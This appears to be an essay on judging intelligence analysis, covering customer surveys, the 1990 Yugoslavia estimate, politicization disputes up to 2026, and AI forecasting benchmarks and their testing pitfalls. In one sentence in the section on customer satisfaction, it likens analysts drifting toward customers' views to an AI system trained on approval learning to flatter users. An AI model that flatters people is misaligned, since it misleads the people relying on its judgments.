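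In a 2015 ODNI survey, customers in policymaking agencies generally rated US intelligence products positively, though ratings varied somewhat, particularly on sourcing. Only 15% of respondents had seen a product from the Office of Naval Intelligence, so the rest could not have had a useful opinion of its work. Improving the office's analysis alone would have done little for most of the officials surveyed. Its products may still have been needed, since the survey may have missed naval commanders who rely on the office.

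ODNI uses a more demanding method to value the systems that collect intelligence. Its *Processes for Assessing the Efficacy and Value of Intelligence Programs* (2016) describes surveys in which each expert on a topic gets a sum of imaginary coins, such as 1,000, to divide among the systems that collect information on it. Customers can call everything very useful on an ordinary survey, but an expert who gives more coins to one system has fewer left for the others. Because every expert divides the same total, the method can't reveal that all the systems together are worth very little.

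ODNI also counts how many reports each system produces and how often analysts cite them in other products, including the President's Daily Brief. A citation is a sign that analysts found the report useful, but the president may not have read the item that cites it.

### Lists of estimates used in policy papers

In the 1950s the CIA tracked which estimates supported the work of the National Security Council, where the president and his senior advisers settled foreign policy. The first *Quarterly Report of Intelligence Support for NSC Policy Papers*, issued in October 1954, matched estimates or other intelligence papers to ten matters that the council had considered over the summer, including Indochina and trade with the Soviet bloc. It listed eight more, such as rubber and Antarctica, for which the council had required no specific intelligence support. The report for January to March 1955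 matched estimates to eight matters and listed 14 that had required no such support, including new policies on Turkey and Korea, where intelligence might well have helped.

These lists are good evidence that relevant estimates were available when officials made policy, but much weaker evidence that the estimates influenced it. The compilers listed eight estimates under a single review of Far East policy in early 1955 but did not record whether any of them changed it. In 1958 they credited a July estimate with supporting a policy paper dated May. The estimate covered how other countries would react if the United States used nuclear weapons in a limited war in the Far East. Riehle infers that the CIA had briefed the council while the estimate was still a draft. He may be right, but the CIA was compiling a record of its own usefulness and had a strong incentive to include doubtful cases.

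An agency could get closer to measuring influence by asking officials to write down their plans before and after reading an estimate.

### The Yugoslavia estimate

No policymaker had asked for the October 1990 estimate on Yugoslavia, which proved largely accurate but had little effect. Marten van Heuven, the National Intelligence Council's officer for Europe, commissioned it because he thought something unusual was happening there. Treverton and Miles (2015), in *Unheeded Warning of War*, recount that the first drafter expected the Yugoslavs to "muddle through" because the army would not allow anything as dark as collapse. Van Heuven had visited Belgrade and did not believe this, so he gave the job to someone else. The final version was far bleaker, and every agency agreed to it without a dissenting footnote.

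The analysts wrote that Yugoslavia would cease to function as a federal state within a year and would probably dissolve within two, and that economic reform would not prevent this. They expected a long Albanian revolt in Kosovo, and they expected Serbia to incite Serb minorities in Croatia and Bosnia in order to absorb territory there, with "bloody shifts of population". They thought European governments would claim to support Yugoslav unity but accept the breakup.

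Most of what the analysts predicted happened. But the Kosovo revolt they expected did not break out, which left Serbia's forces free to fight elsewhere, and the analysts misjudged how fast the country would descend into civil war. They also paid little attention to Bosnia, where the worst fighting took place. One of their key judgments, quoted in the State Department's *The Breakup of Yugoslavia, 1990–1992*, was that a full-scale war between the republics was "unlikely".

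A grader would have to decide whether the wars in Croatia and Bosnia, in which Serbia backed local Serb forces, were wars between republics. Suppose the grader scores three judgments: that the federation would stop functioning within a year, that it would probably dissolve within two, and that war between the republics was unlikely. If the first is treated as 100% and the other two are set at the middle of the current US ranges for "probably" and "unlikely", the average Brier score is 0.19 if the wars count and 0.07 if they do not. Both are better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. The Kosovo forecast is also disputed, since Riehle treats it as correct and Treverton and Miles treat it as an error. An armed revolt did begin there in the late 1990s, so the grade depends on how much time the grader allows for the forecast to come true.

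### Why officials did not act on it

Treverton and Miles interviewed former officials and read oral histories by others. Many of these officials had been preoccupied with Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and with the weakening Soviet Union. James Dobbins, then the State Department's acting assistant secretary for European affairs, thought the long notice had counted against the estimate, because officials would have agreed that a crisis a year away was a problem and left it for later.

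Some of the most senior readers knew Yugoslavia well. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, had been air attaché in Belgrade, and Lawrence Eagleburger, the deputy secretary of state, had been ambassador there. Treverton and Miles suggest that both were reluctant to accept the end of a country they regarded as a good answer to the region's divisions. Robert Gates, then Scowcroft's deputy, had also studied the region and remembered it differently. He said that all three knew the history of the conflict and saw almost no chance of solving it. If so, the problem was that they saw nothing to do about the warning, not that they disbelieved it.

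The analysts offered no help with that. Dobbins wanted them to identify "pressure points", and said that without these "you might as well send it straight to the outbox". Robert Hutchings, who handled European affairs on the National Security Council staff, thought they should also have described ways of managing the breakup. Van Heuven replied that this would probably have destroyed the agencies' agreement, and that the estimate was not meant to judge policy.

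Treverton and Miles also blame Cold War habits of thought. American officials had used "self-determination" as a polite way to call for freeing the Soviet satellites, which made it awkward to oppose the same demand from Croats and Slovenes. As the Soviet threat faded, many officials no longer thought Yugoslavia mattered much.

The estimate would have met most tradecraft standards, though a strict grader would have marked it down for relevance because it left out what a breakup would mean for US interests. Its decision value is harder to judge. Dick Cheney, then defense secretary, did not think Yugoslavia was important enough to justify military intervention, and still held that view in 2000. No forecast was likely to change his mind about sending troops. But there were options short of sending troops. European governments had urged the Americans to wait at least until Serbia's elections in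 December 1990, and Hutchings later called agreeing to this a mistake. The analysts' warning that the Europeans would not prevent the breakup was directly relevant to that choice. The warning could have had some value, but apparently nobody changed course because of it.

### Marrin's explanation, and a reply

Stephen Marrin has a more general explanation for the limited influence of strategic analysis, which covers broad questions rather than immediate operations. Policymakers assess the situation themselves before making a decision, so an intelligence assessment repeats a step they have already taken. The report seems redundant to them if the analysts agree, and they will usually prefer their own judgment if the analysts disagree.

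The Yugoslavia estimate got both reactions. David Gompert, who ran European affairs on the National Security Council staff, said it basically confirmed what he already knew. According to Van Heuven, officials at the policy level thought it was overblown. If Marrin is right, an influence score depends heavily on officials' prior beliefs, which analysts can't control. His argument is less convincing on questions where policymakers have not formed a view. Riehle notes that analysts who support police work or military operations more often see the results of what they write.

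Critics of the agencies have replied that analysis nobody uses is wasted, however accurate it is. Richard Haass, a diplomat who directed one of the 1996 reviews of US intelligence, told senior CIA analysts that they "must not produce literature" but results. Another 1996 panel, whose report Davis summarizes, proposed judging intelligence by the "test of the marketplace". Intelligence was failing that test outside the Defense Department, because officials relied increasingly on news media, think tanks and their own staffs. Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of central intelligence, found that US intelligence had called events correctly about three times in four, but Lowenthal and Marks report that he considered usefulness to policymakers a better test than the accuracy rate.

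The critics are right that an accurate report does no good if it affects no one. But low influence alone does not show what needs fixing. The Israeli journalist Ben Caspit partly blamed Israel's failure to anticipate the Hamas attack of October 2023 on a database that officials had to search themselves, when analysts should have sent them the warnings. An agency can fix that, but it can do much less about an official who reads the warning and is too busy with another war to respond. The market comparison is also loose, because officials do not pay for their intelligence and may never learn whether it was better than what they read in the newspaper.

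### Are customers the best judges?

Customers are the best judges of analysis if they know what they need, can recognize help when they get it, and report it honestly.

Policymakers know things about their own work that analysts do not. Gompert could say that in 1990 he had lacked a course of action whose consequences "would not be horrible". Policymakers are less likely to know what they will need next year. In a CIA collection of essays on analysts and policymakers, the editors say intelligence officers must show busy policymakers, many of whom serve for limited terms, what the agencies can do for them. Policymakers' stated needs are therefore a good guide for analysts supporting a negotiation already under way, but a poor one for deciding which distant dangers to study.

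An official can easily tell whether a report was clear, arrived on time and answered the question, but it is harder to tell whether it was true. Colin Powell could not have seen from a well-organized briefing that Curveball had made up his stories about mobile weapons plants. Lowenthal and Marks add that policymakers judge usefulness by different standards, depending on their preferences, their tolerance for ambiguity and what they think intelligence is for. A customer who expects policy recommendations may rate US analysts poorly for obeying the rule against making them. Scowcroft and Eagleburger's long experience of Yugoslavia may have made it harder for them to recognize good analysis, although knowing the subject should make this easier.

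Officials who try to report honestly on an estimate's value may still misremember what they knew before reading it. Several officials later said that the Yugoslavia estimate had told them nothing new. Treverton and Miles think this was true by late 1991, after events had borne the estimate out, but not when it first appeared. In November 1990 one official told The New York Times that it was almost time to write Yugoslavia's death certificate, while another was not willing to write the country off. The US ambassador in Belgrade, Warren Zimmermann, feared that the estimate's "air of inevitability" would discourage efforts to prevent the worst.

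Officials may also have reasons not to share credit. Thomas Fingar, a former senior US analyst, said Washington recognizes only two possibilities, "policy success and intelligence failure". When Libya agreed to give up its weapons of mass destruction, the public saw a diplomatic victory, although the agreement followed six months of intensive intelligence work. Officials may be just as tempted to blame analysts when a policy goes badly, and this pressure can affect what analysts write.

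An agency can reduce memory errors by asking officials soon after a decision how useful the analysis was, but they may not yet know whether it was right. If the agency waits until the outcome is clear, officials have more reason to claim credit or shift blame.

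## When pleasing policymakers distorts analysis

An agency that rewards analysts for satisfying their customers gives them a reason to write what customers want to hear. This is one source of politicization, which can distort both the analysis and its evaluation. In *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, Davis calls an assessment politicized if the analyst deliberately distorts it to support or oppose a policy, a political group or an ideology. He also includes assessments that are just as distorted because the analyst conspicuously ignored sound tradecraft, whatever the motive. The broad definition makes sense, since a slanted report misleads its reader either way. But it also lets anyone who dislikes a report look for faults in its method and call it politicized.

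### Forms of politicization

Direct pressure is the easiest form to recognize. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) recalls giving in to it as a junior analyst in Baghdad in March 2005. A general due to speak to the president within the hour sat down at her laptop, deleted a graph showing that attacks were rising, and told her to print the rest, which she did.

Analysts can also censor themselves. A RAND study reported by The Intercept (2024) quotes John Gentry, a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, who said that analysts in the Obama years left subjects out of regular updates "because the results might displease superiors." He called this "politicization by omission." Such omissions are hard to detect because a grader sees only what the analyst wrote.

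Officials can mislead people without changing the analysis, by choosing which parts to use. Curlee's latest example is from July 2026, when the White House declassified raw reports to support the president's claim that China had interfered in the 2020 election. The agencies had jointly concluded that China did not try to affect the result. One CIA note in the release had no date, no authoring office and no description of its sources.

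Some analysts slant their work to suit their own politics. Cobb County Courier's *Why Americans need well-informed national security decisions* cites an investigation that found intelligence workers at many levels made political value judgments during Trump's first term. In January 2021 Barry Zulauf, then ODNI's ombudsman for complaints of bias, told the Senate that some China analysts had been reluctant to see their work support policies they disagreed with. Russia analysts, meanwhile, said managers were holding back their reports on Russian election interference because customers did not receive them well.

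### What officials may fairly ask

Davis was writing during a dispute between the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies over whether Iraq had ties to al-Qaeda. He thought such quarrels were normal. In his view, officials may change the question, ask analysts to recheck their evidence and assumptions, and request further papers, even if they want support for a view they already hold. They may also have good reason to persist, because a one-in-four chance can be very important to the official who has to deal with it, even though an analyst who thinks the odds are three to one against is ready to move on.

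Davis warned analysts not to raise false alarms whenever they lost control of a report's conclusion. He wanted them to fix any real faults in their tradecraft and then stand by their judgment if the evidence still supported it.

Reasonable questions can distort analysis if officials ask them only about unwelcome reports. Davis acknowledged that officials raise or lower the standard of proof to suit their agendas. When one analyst reported that something harmful to an administration's policy was almost certainly happening, a critic replied that the evidence would not win a murder conviction in an American court.

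Suppose that analysts write 50 alarming reports and 50 reassuring ones, and that ten of each are wrong. Officials send back only the alarming reports for review, and the analysts correct five of the ten that are wrong. Every correction is justified, but five false alarms and ten false reassurances remain, so most of the remaining errors favor what the officials hoped to hear.

### How satisfaction selects for agreeable analysis

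Suppose the ambassador in Country X badly wants to keep the embassy open, and so likes any report that puts the chance of a coup at 7.5% and dislikes any that puts it at 70%. One analyst gives the well-informed service's calibrated forecasts, which are 70% one time in five and 7.5% otherwise. A second analyst always says 7.5%. If evacuation costs 10 and a coup with the staff still there costs 40, their records look like this:

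| | Reports the ambassador likes | Brier score (lower is better) | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst | 80% | 0.0975 | 3.6 |
| Second analyst | 100% | 0.176 | 0 |

An agency that promoted people on customer satisfaction would choose the second analyst, whose forecasts are worth nothing to the decision.

The second analyst may be sincere. Analysts often disagree honestly, and those who happen to share a customer's opinions tend to get better ratings and more access. If they become managers, they will choose the next generation of analysts. An agency can drift toward its customers' views this way without anyone lying, much as an AI system trained on users' approval can learn to flatter them. The ambassador would probably notice the problem after one or two unexpected coups. An official whose mistakes will emerge only after he leaves office has less reason to prefer the first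 analyst.

### Vietnam, the Gates hearings and Iraq

The political scientist Joshua Rovner's 2011 book *Fixing the Facts* examines when leaders pressure analysts. In Curlee's summary of the argument, the pressure usually starts when a leader oversells a policy in public and then needs the intelligence to match.

Vietnam fits this well. In 1964 the CIA's estimators doubted that losing South Vietnam would quickly bring down the rest of Southeast Asia, and President Johnson simply ignored them. By 1967 he was telling the public that the war was going well. The military insisted on a low count of enemy forces, and the CIA's leaders accepted it over the objections of their analyst Samuel Adams. The scale of the Tet Offensive a few months later showed that the count had been too low. The comparison is useful because Johnson was president in both years, although the war had changed a great deal.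 Rovner's cases are famous, well-documented disputes, so they are weaker evidence about how often analysts quietly censor themselves.

At the 1991 Senate hearings on Robert Gates's nomination to lead US intelligence, former colleagues accused him of slanting analysis of the Soviet Union in the 1980s to suit the CIA's director, William Casey. One dispute was over a 1985 paper that made the case for Soviet involvement in the attempt to kill Pope John Paul II. Gates denied the charge and said he had demanded better work from analysts who resented criticism. The Senate confirmed him by 64 votes to 31.

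An internal CIA review of the paper had pointed to managers a level or two below Gates, who were responding to what they thought he and Casey wanted. If that is right, analysts could have felt pushed toward a conclusion without Gates ever ordering one. As director, Gates commissioned a study of politicization and created an ombudsman to hear complaints about it.

Investigators disagreed about whether policymakers had pressured analysts over the Iraq estimate. In 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments about Iraq's weapons. The WMD Commission agreed, but added that analysts had worked in a climate that did not encourage skepticism. Democrats on the Senate committee cited the CIA's ombudsman, who had said the administration's "hammering" of analysts was harder than any he had seen in 32 years at the agency.

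These findings can be reconciled. The investigators relied heavily on asking analysts whether pressure had changed their conclusions, and people may not know what made them less skeptical. But officials pressed hard for evidence of an alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda, and, as Jervis pointed out, the analysts never endorsed one. Pressure probably had the most effect on the weapons question, where officials wanted to hear what most analysts already believed.

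### The firings of May 2025

Early in Trump's second term, the White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government was directing the gang Tren de Aragua inside the United States. The administration wanted to deport suspected members under the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime law, and a yes would have strengthened its legal case. The council thought it unlikely that the government was directing the gang.

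According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty*, the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), told the council to revise the paper so that nobody could use it "against the DNI or POTUS." The council softened the wording in April but kept its conclusion. Gabbard's office released the revised paper in early May under the Freedom of Information Act, and within days Gabbard fired the council's acting chair and his deputy. Her deputy chief of staff called them "Biden holdovers" and said they were fired for "politicizing intelligence." The emails and the timing make it more likely that they were fired because the paper's conclusion was unwelcome.

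In July 2026, Raw Story's *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026) and Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) described growing fear among CIA analysts. Both drew on one article by Shane Harris in The Atlantic. Harris reported that, according to an annual survey by the agency's ombudsman, many more CIA employees were worried about political influence on analysis than before Trump's return. The CIA has not published the results. Harris relied on several unnamed people who knew them, and he could not say how many employees had responded.

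The survey is voluntary, so worried analysts may be more likely to fill it in. That was presumably also true in earlier years, so the increase is more informative than the level. According to Raw Story, respondents were particularly unhappy that Gabbard had revoked the clearances of dozens of serving and retired officials.

In The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said that another survey, a legally required one of the intelligence workforce, showed people beginning to "feel very real political pressure" in 2025. Both surveys are evidence that analysts feel pressure, but they do not show how much that pressure has changed what analysts write.

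### The review of the 2016 Russia assessment

Tradecraft standards give analysts some protection from pressure, because they can answer an angry official by pointing to the evidence. But officials can also use the standards to attack analysis they dislike.

In May 2025 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered a review of the agencies' December 2016 assessment of Russian interference in that year's presidential election. CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) concentrated on its most disputed judgment, that Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had "aspired" to help Trump win. The reviewers, from the agency's own analysis branch, found serious faults in the process:

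- The main authors had less than a week to write the draft and less than two days to agree on it with other agencies.
- Most participants first saw the key secret report at the only coordination meeting or just before it.
- One working day before that meeting, the CIA's director at the time, John Brennan, told his staff that the agency heads already agreed about Russia's intentions.
- The agency heads attached a summary of the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump and Russia, over the objections of the CIA's senior Russia managers.

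The reviewers also thought that the "aspired" judgment deserved moderate confidence, not the high confidence the CIA and FBI gave it. The judgment depended mainly on one report, and the authors had left out credible reporting that Putin was more ambivalent. The National Security Agency had made the same objection to the confidence level in 2016 and chose moderate confidence, so Ratcliffe's staff did not invent this criticism to please him.

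Yet the reviewers called the assessment "defensible" overall. They credited it with more rigor than most, citing its 173 intelligence reports and 74 open sources, and noted that the drafters consistently denied feeling pressure to reach particular conclusions. The CIA (2025) press release listed the faults in the process but left out this verdict. According to The Japan Times, Ratcliffe went further on social media, writing that Obama-era officials had "manipulated intelligence and silenced career professionals — all to get Trump." The review shows that senior officials overruled career staff about the dossier, but it does not support his claim about their motive.

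The reviewers also questioned whether the assessment needed the "aspired" judgment, since a weakly supported claim could distract readers from the stronger findings. That advice fits badly with ICD 203's instruction that analysts not avoid difficult judgments. Stating the judgment with moderate confidence would have addressed both concerns.

The CIA routinely reviews its work on controversial subjects, but officers considered this assessment too politically sensitive to review when it came out. The agency therefore did not conduct such a review until more than eight years later, under a director chosen by the president whom the assessment had angered.

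### The 19 reports of February 2026

On February 20, 2026, the CIA (2026) announced that Ratcliffe had ordered 19 reports retracted or substantially revised. The agency said the reports fell short of its tradecraft standards and had "failed to be independent of political consideration." The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders appointed by the president, had identified them after reviewing hundreds of reports from the past decade. An internal review led by the CIA's deputy director agreed with the board. The agency withdrew 17 reports, revised two, and published redacted versions of three.

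A senior CIA official explained the objections to reporters. Dunleavy and Solomon (2026), in *Biased Spies*, give his or her reasons for each of the three:

| Report | The official's objection |
|---|---|
| Women's roles in violent white extremist movements (2021) | Analysts "should not be spending their time" on this, and they took sides in social and gender debates |
| Pandemic shortages of contraceptives in poor countries (2020) | Analysts should not cite "unobjective" sources such as Planned Parenthood |
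| Pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015) | The CIA should not "wade into political debates about LGBT issues" |

The complaint about sources is the closest to an ordinary tradecraft criticism. ICD 203 requires analysts to describe a source's motives and possible bias, though it does not forbid citing groups with an interest in the subject. In one passage that Dunleavy and Solomon quote, the contraceptives report attributes figures on clinic closures to "a Western NGO" without describing the group's interests. An editor could have fixed this by adding a clause, so it seems a weak reason to withdraw the whole report.

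The complaint about analysts' time is about priorities. A subject can seem a poor use of time under one president and a good use under another, but neither opinion shows that the analysis was biased.

Davis considered it legitimate for analysts to identify ways of advancing an established policy, but such opportunity analysis can look like advocacy once the policy changes. The 2015 report suggested that support for gender studies at universities in the region "may offer an opportunity" for the United States, whose policy at the time was to promote LGBT rights. The Federalist's *CIA Yanks 19 Docs ‘Compromised’ By Leftist Activism* (2026) described the report as advocating LGBT academic programs.

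Brian O'Neill, a former reviewer of the President's Daily Brief, read all three reports and argued in The Contrarian that the agency had not made its case. He thought the reports stated clear judgments, cited their evidence and explained the implications without recommending policy. He added that other former officials who had read them thought they reflected the priorities of past administrations rather than basic flaws in tradecraft.

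Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, defends the extremism report partly on its accuracy. The analysts had written that women were taking on new roles in propaganda and recruitment. In 2025 a US court sentenced Dallas Humber, a leader of the Terrorgram Collective who had played a large part in its propaganda, to 30 years in prison for crimes that included soliciting murder. One case cannot confirm a trend, but Stabile also cites European research that suggests the same one. His evidence is a better defense against the charge that the subject was trivial than against the charge of bias, because biased analysis can still produce a correct judgment.

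The retractions also have defenders outside the agency. Gentry, who had complained of bias under Obama, argues in *DEI Effects On CIA Analyses And National Policymaking* (2026) that the three reports, written under three presidents, show how diversity policies had biased the CIA's work. Lyngaas reports in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* that Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he had been sending such reports back for years because "they contain no intelligence". Cotton was judging the reports' usefulness as a customer, and the CIA supported his complaint in terms of tradecraft.

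How the board chose the reports is a bigger problem than any single objection. The Federalist says the board examined 300 reports and that it is unclear how they were selected. ODNI's tradecraft graders, by contrast, use a random sample. Gentry describes all 17 withdrawn reports as having biases related to diversity policies. Weak sourcing is unlikely to be confined to one group of politically sensitive subjects, so either the CIA's failures were unusually concentrated there or the board was looking for them there.

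The agency could find out by mixing the 19 reports with others of the same type and age, including some whose conclusions the administration likes. Trained graders who did not know which reports the board had chosen could then score them all. If the 19 did clearly worse, Ratcliffe would have a much stronger case.

### Who should do the judging

Ratcliffe says that the CIA's leaders have a responsibility to correct the record when they find that analysis has fallen short. In this case they acted on the findings of an outside board. It is reasonable to use outsiders because colleagues who share a bias may not notice it, and Zulauf's findings about the China analysts suggest that this danger is real. But the president appointed this board's members. Stabile notes that they included Devin Nunes, a former congressman who became prominent by disputing the agencies' findings on the 2016 election.

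Senator Mark Warner, the Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, drew the opposite conclusion. He said that judgments about analytic integrity "must be made by intelligence professionals" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products*, 2026). This would keep politicians from grading reports about their own policies, but it would not help much if the professionals avoided an awkward review, as they did after the 2016 assessment.

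Curlee would let directors overrule their analysts, but not in secret. She wants Congress to write the analytic standards into law and require a written reason for any retraction, to be sent to the intelligence committees with any dissents. She would also protect the ombudsman from dismissal without notice and make the position report directly to those committees. ODNI's ombudsman now answers to the leaders analysts may be complaining about. Just Security proposes a review board independent of ODNI and would require agencies to disclose significant changes that political appointees make to major assessments.

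These measures would make interference easier to see, but they depend on people in Congress who have their own political interests. Betts, in *The Intelligence Community’s Politicization*, doubts that either party would accept evidence offered by the other. He suggests giving intelligence chiefs fixed terms that do not end with an administration, or appointing a Director of National Intelligence from the opposing party. A president who wants agreeable analysis is unlikely to support either change.

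Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Himes, who will chair the House committee, plans to investigate whether analysts have been censoring themselves. Republicans can object to his inquiry for much the same reasons Warner objected to the president's board.

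## Judging AI by its forecasting record

Suppose the ambassador in Country X asks an AI system whether there will be a coup within six months, and whether the president is secretly planning to break a treaty. Everyone will know about the coup by the end of the six months, but nobody may ever learn the truth about the treaty. The system has an excellent record of forecasting coups, elections and other public events. The case for trusting its answer about the treaty has three premises:

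1. The system is accurate on questions whose answers become known.
2. Questions whose answers never become known are similar to those.
3. The system works the same way on both.

People trust human experts for much the same reasons, but they know from long experience which human skills go together. They have very little experience of which AI skills do.

### AI forecasters against people

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes an AI forecaster as a general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through a long research process. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares such systems with superforecasters, the elite group that the Good Judgment Project first identified. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and software generates the rest from databases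 on subjects such as share prices and armed clashes.

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test on which superforecasters outperformed the best models. A later update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, where lower is better. The median forecast from members of the public had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year.

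By July 2026 AI systems had probably closed the remaining gap with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were 14 to 16%. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which more often call for judgment about one-off events.

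The evidence about human forecasters is thin. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, points out in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the superforecasters' scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, in which they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) counts 39 superforecasters and only 57 market questions with known outcomes. The AI systems answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. It planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

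Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids this problem by giving bots and professional forecasters the same questions and hiding the professionals' answers from the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how a team of leading bots has done against the professionals, with zero meaning a tie:

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
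| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots would score roughly −20 if they gave 57% to something that happened and the professionals gave it 70%. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. The spring comparison covered only 99 questions, so it could easily miss a modest difference in skill. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer when ranked individually.

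*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete alongside people. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he wrote that the best models still could not compete with the best people. An agency can reasonably accept that the best systems are now about as accurate as top human forecasters on public questions that resolve within months.

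### AI forecasters against markets

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see a recent market price, so a system can do well by copying it. Dominus compared 527 entries, including the superforecasters', with the market. After allowing for the number of comparisons, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. The test was harsh because it used the price on the day the forecasts were due, while the forecasters had seen one from ten days earlier. Still, about 75% of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying the older price would have done.

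Models without elaborate research tools forecast much better when they are given the market price. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored about 68 with the price and 51.5 without it. Cassi's system does its own research and may need the price less. But Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system that relied heavily on market-based trackers only matched the market. There is no market on whether the president of Country X secretly plans to break a treaty, so an agency should find out how well a system forecasts without market prices before using it on such questions.

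### Tests on past events

Live tests take months, so researchers use backtesting to get results sooner. They pick a past date, choose a model whose training data ends before it, and limit the model's searches to documents published by that date. They ask the model about events between that date and the present, and score the answers immediately.

A backtest is fair only if nothing from after the chosen date reaches the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers can leak.

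A model tested on past events may already know the outcomes. One version of GPT-4o denied knowing about anything after October 2023. When researchers told it that its knowledge ended in November, it gave the correct date of a mid-November meeting between the US and Chinese presidents. It could have guessed, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting. Instructing a model to ignore later events does not solve the problem. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models cannot reliably tell which of their knowledge is too recent. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites similar evidence that asking a model to "pretend not to know" an outcome does not reproduce real ignorance. Fischhoff's readers had the same trouble when he asked them to disregard how a war had ended.

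Searches restricted to older pages can also leak answers. Website owners update old pages without changing the date, and search engines use current information to rank old documents. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.

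Even the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose that in 2025 a researcher tests a model with a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the researcher can know the answer in 2025 only if it is "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one set and 10% in another revealed their answers in this way.

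Leakage rules out many of the cases that intelligence agencies would most like to use. A current model was almost certainly trained on reports of what the search teams found in Iraq, so its forecast from a 2002 file would be little evidence of forecasting skill. ForecastBench prevents leakage by using only questions about events that are still undecided, but researchers then have to wait for the outcomes.

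### What is easier than with human analysts

The Canadian analysts whom Mandel and Barnes studied took about six years to produce 1,514 usable forecasts. An AI system could answer that many questions in days. It can give exact probabilities, so readers don't have to interpret words like "likely". An agency can also ask it the same question a hundred times, or change one fact and see how far the probability moves, which is harder to do with a human analyst, who would remember the previous answer.

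AI systems also have no careers to protect, whereas fear of a record of mistakes was one reason US agencies resisted prediction markets. The companies that sell AI systems may still be wary of having them scored.

A large number of forecasts can still be weak evidence if they cover few questions. Dominus analyzed 423,396 forecasts, but on only about 3,000 market questions. Running one model a thousand times on a single question produces a thousand forecasts but only one outcome to check them against. Adding more systems to a team does not necessarily improve its score. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the top ten.

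Outcomes are also often linked. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system forecasting US politics in 2025 before the 2024 election. Honest forecasts would allow for either candidate winning. A system that assumed a particular winner would have about an even chance of an outstanding record, and so a better chance of topping the leaderboard. An agency that buys the best of several hundred systems may therefore be buying a lucky one. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but three had slipped below them by April as more questions resolved. Testing a system in several separate periods would make such luck easier to spot.

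### Are the unanswerable questions similar?

For intelligence work, this is probably the weakest part of the argument. Paleka and colleagues reproduce an early count of 6,402 ForecastBench questions. About half came from one database of armed conflict, and only 19 came from a platform that specialized in geopolitics, technology and policy. RAND later ran that platform, the successor to INFER, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative says it has since closed. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes live tests for including questions about chess ratings and podcast rankings.

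Nobody can score a system on questions without known answers, but researchers can check whether its skill carries over from one kind of checkable question to another. So far, it has not always carried over. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, the kind Kendall wanted analysts to answer. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions.

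Alexander also notes that both human and AI forecasters keep underestimating progress in AI. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year. OpenAI released an AI solution to one of them in September. One unlikely event doesn't prove that a 5% forecast was wrong, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that forecasters with a good general record may still be unreliable on a fast-changing subject.

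The institute is now using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to test forecasts about cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which they can't do with a real government. They could then score a forecast of what plotters would have done without a warning, although accurate forecasts in a game would be limited evidence of accuracy about Country X.

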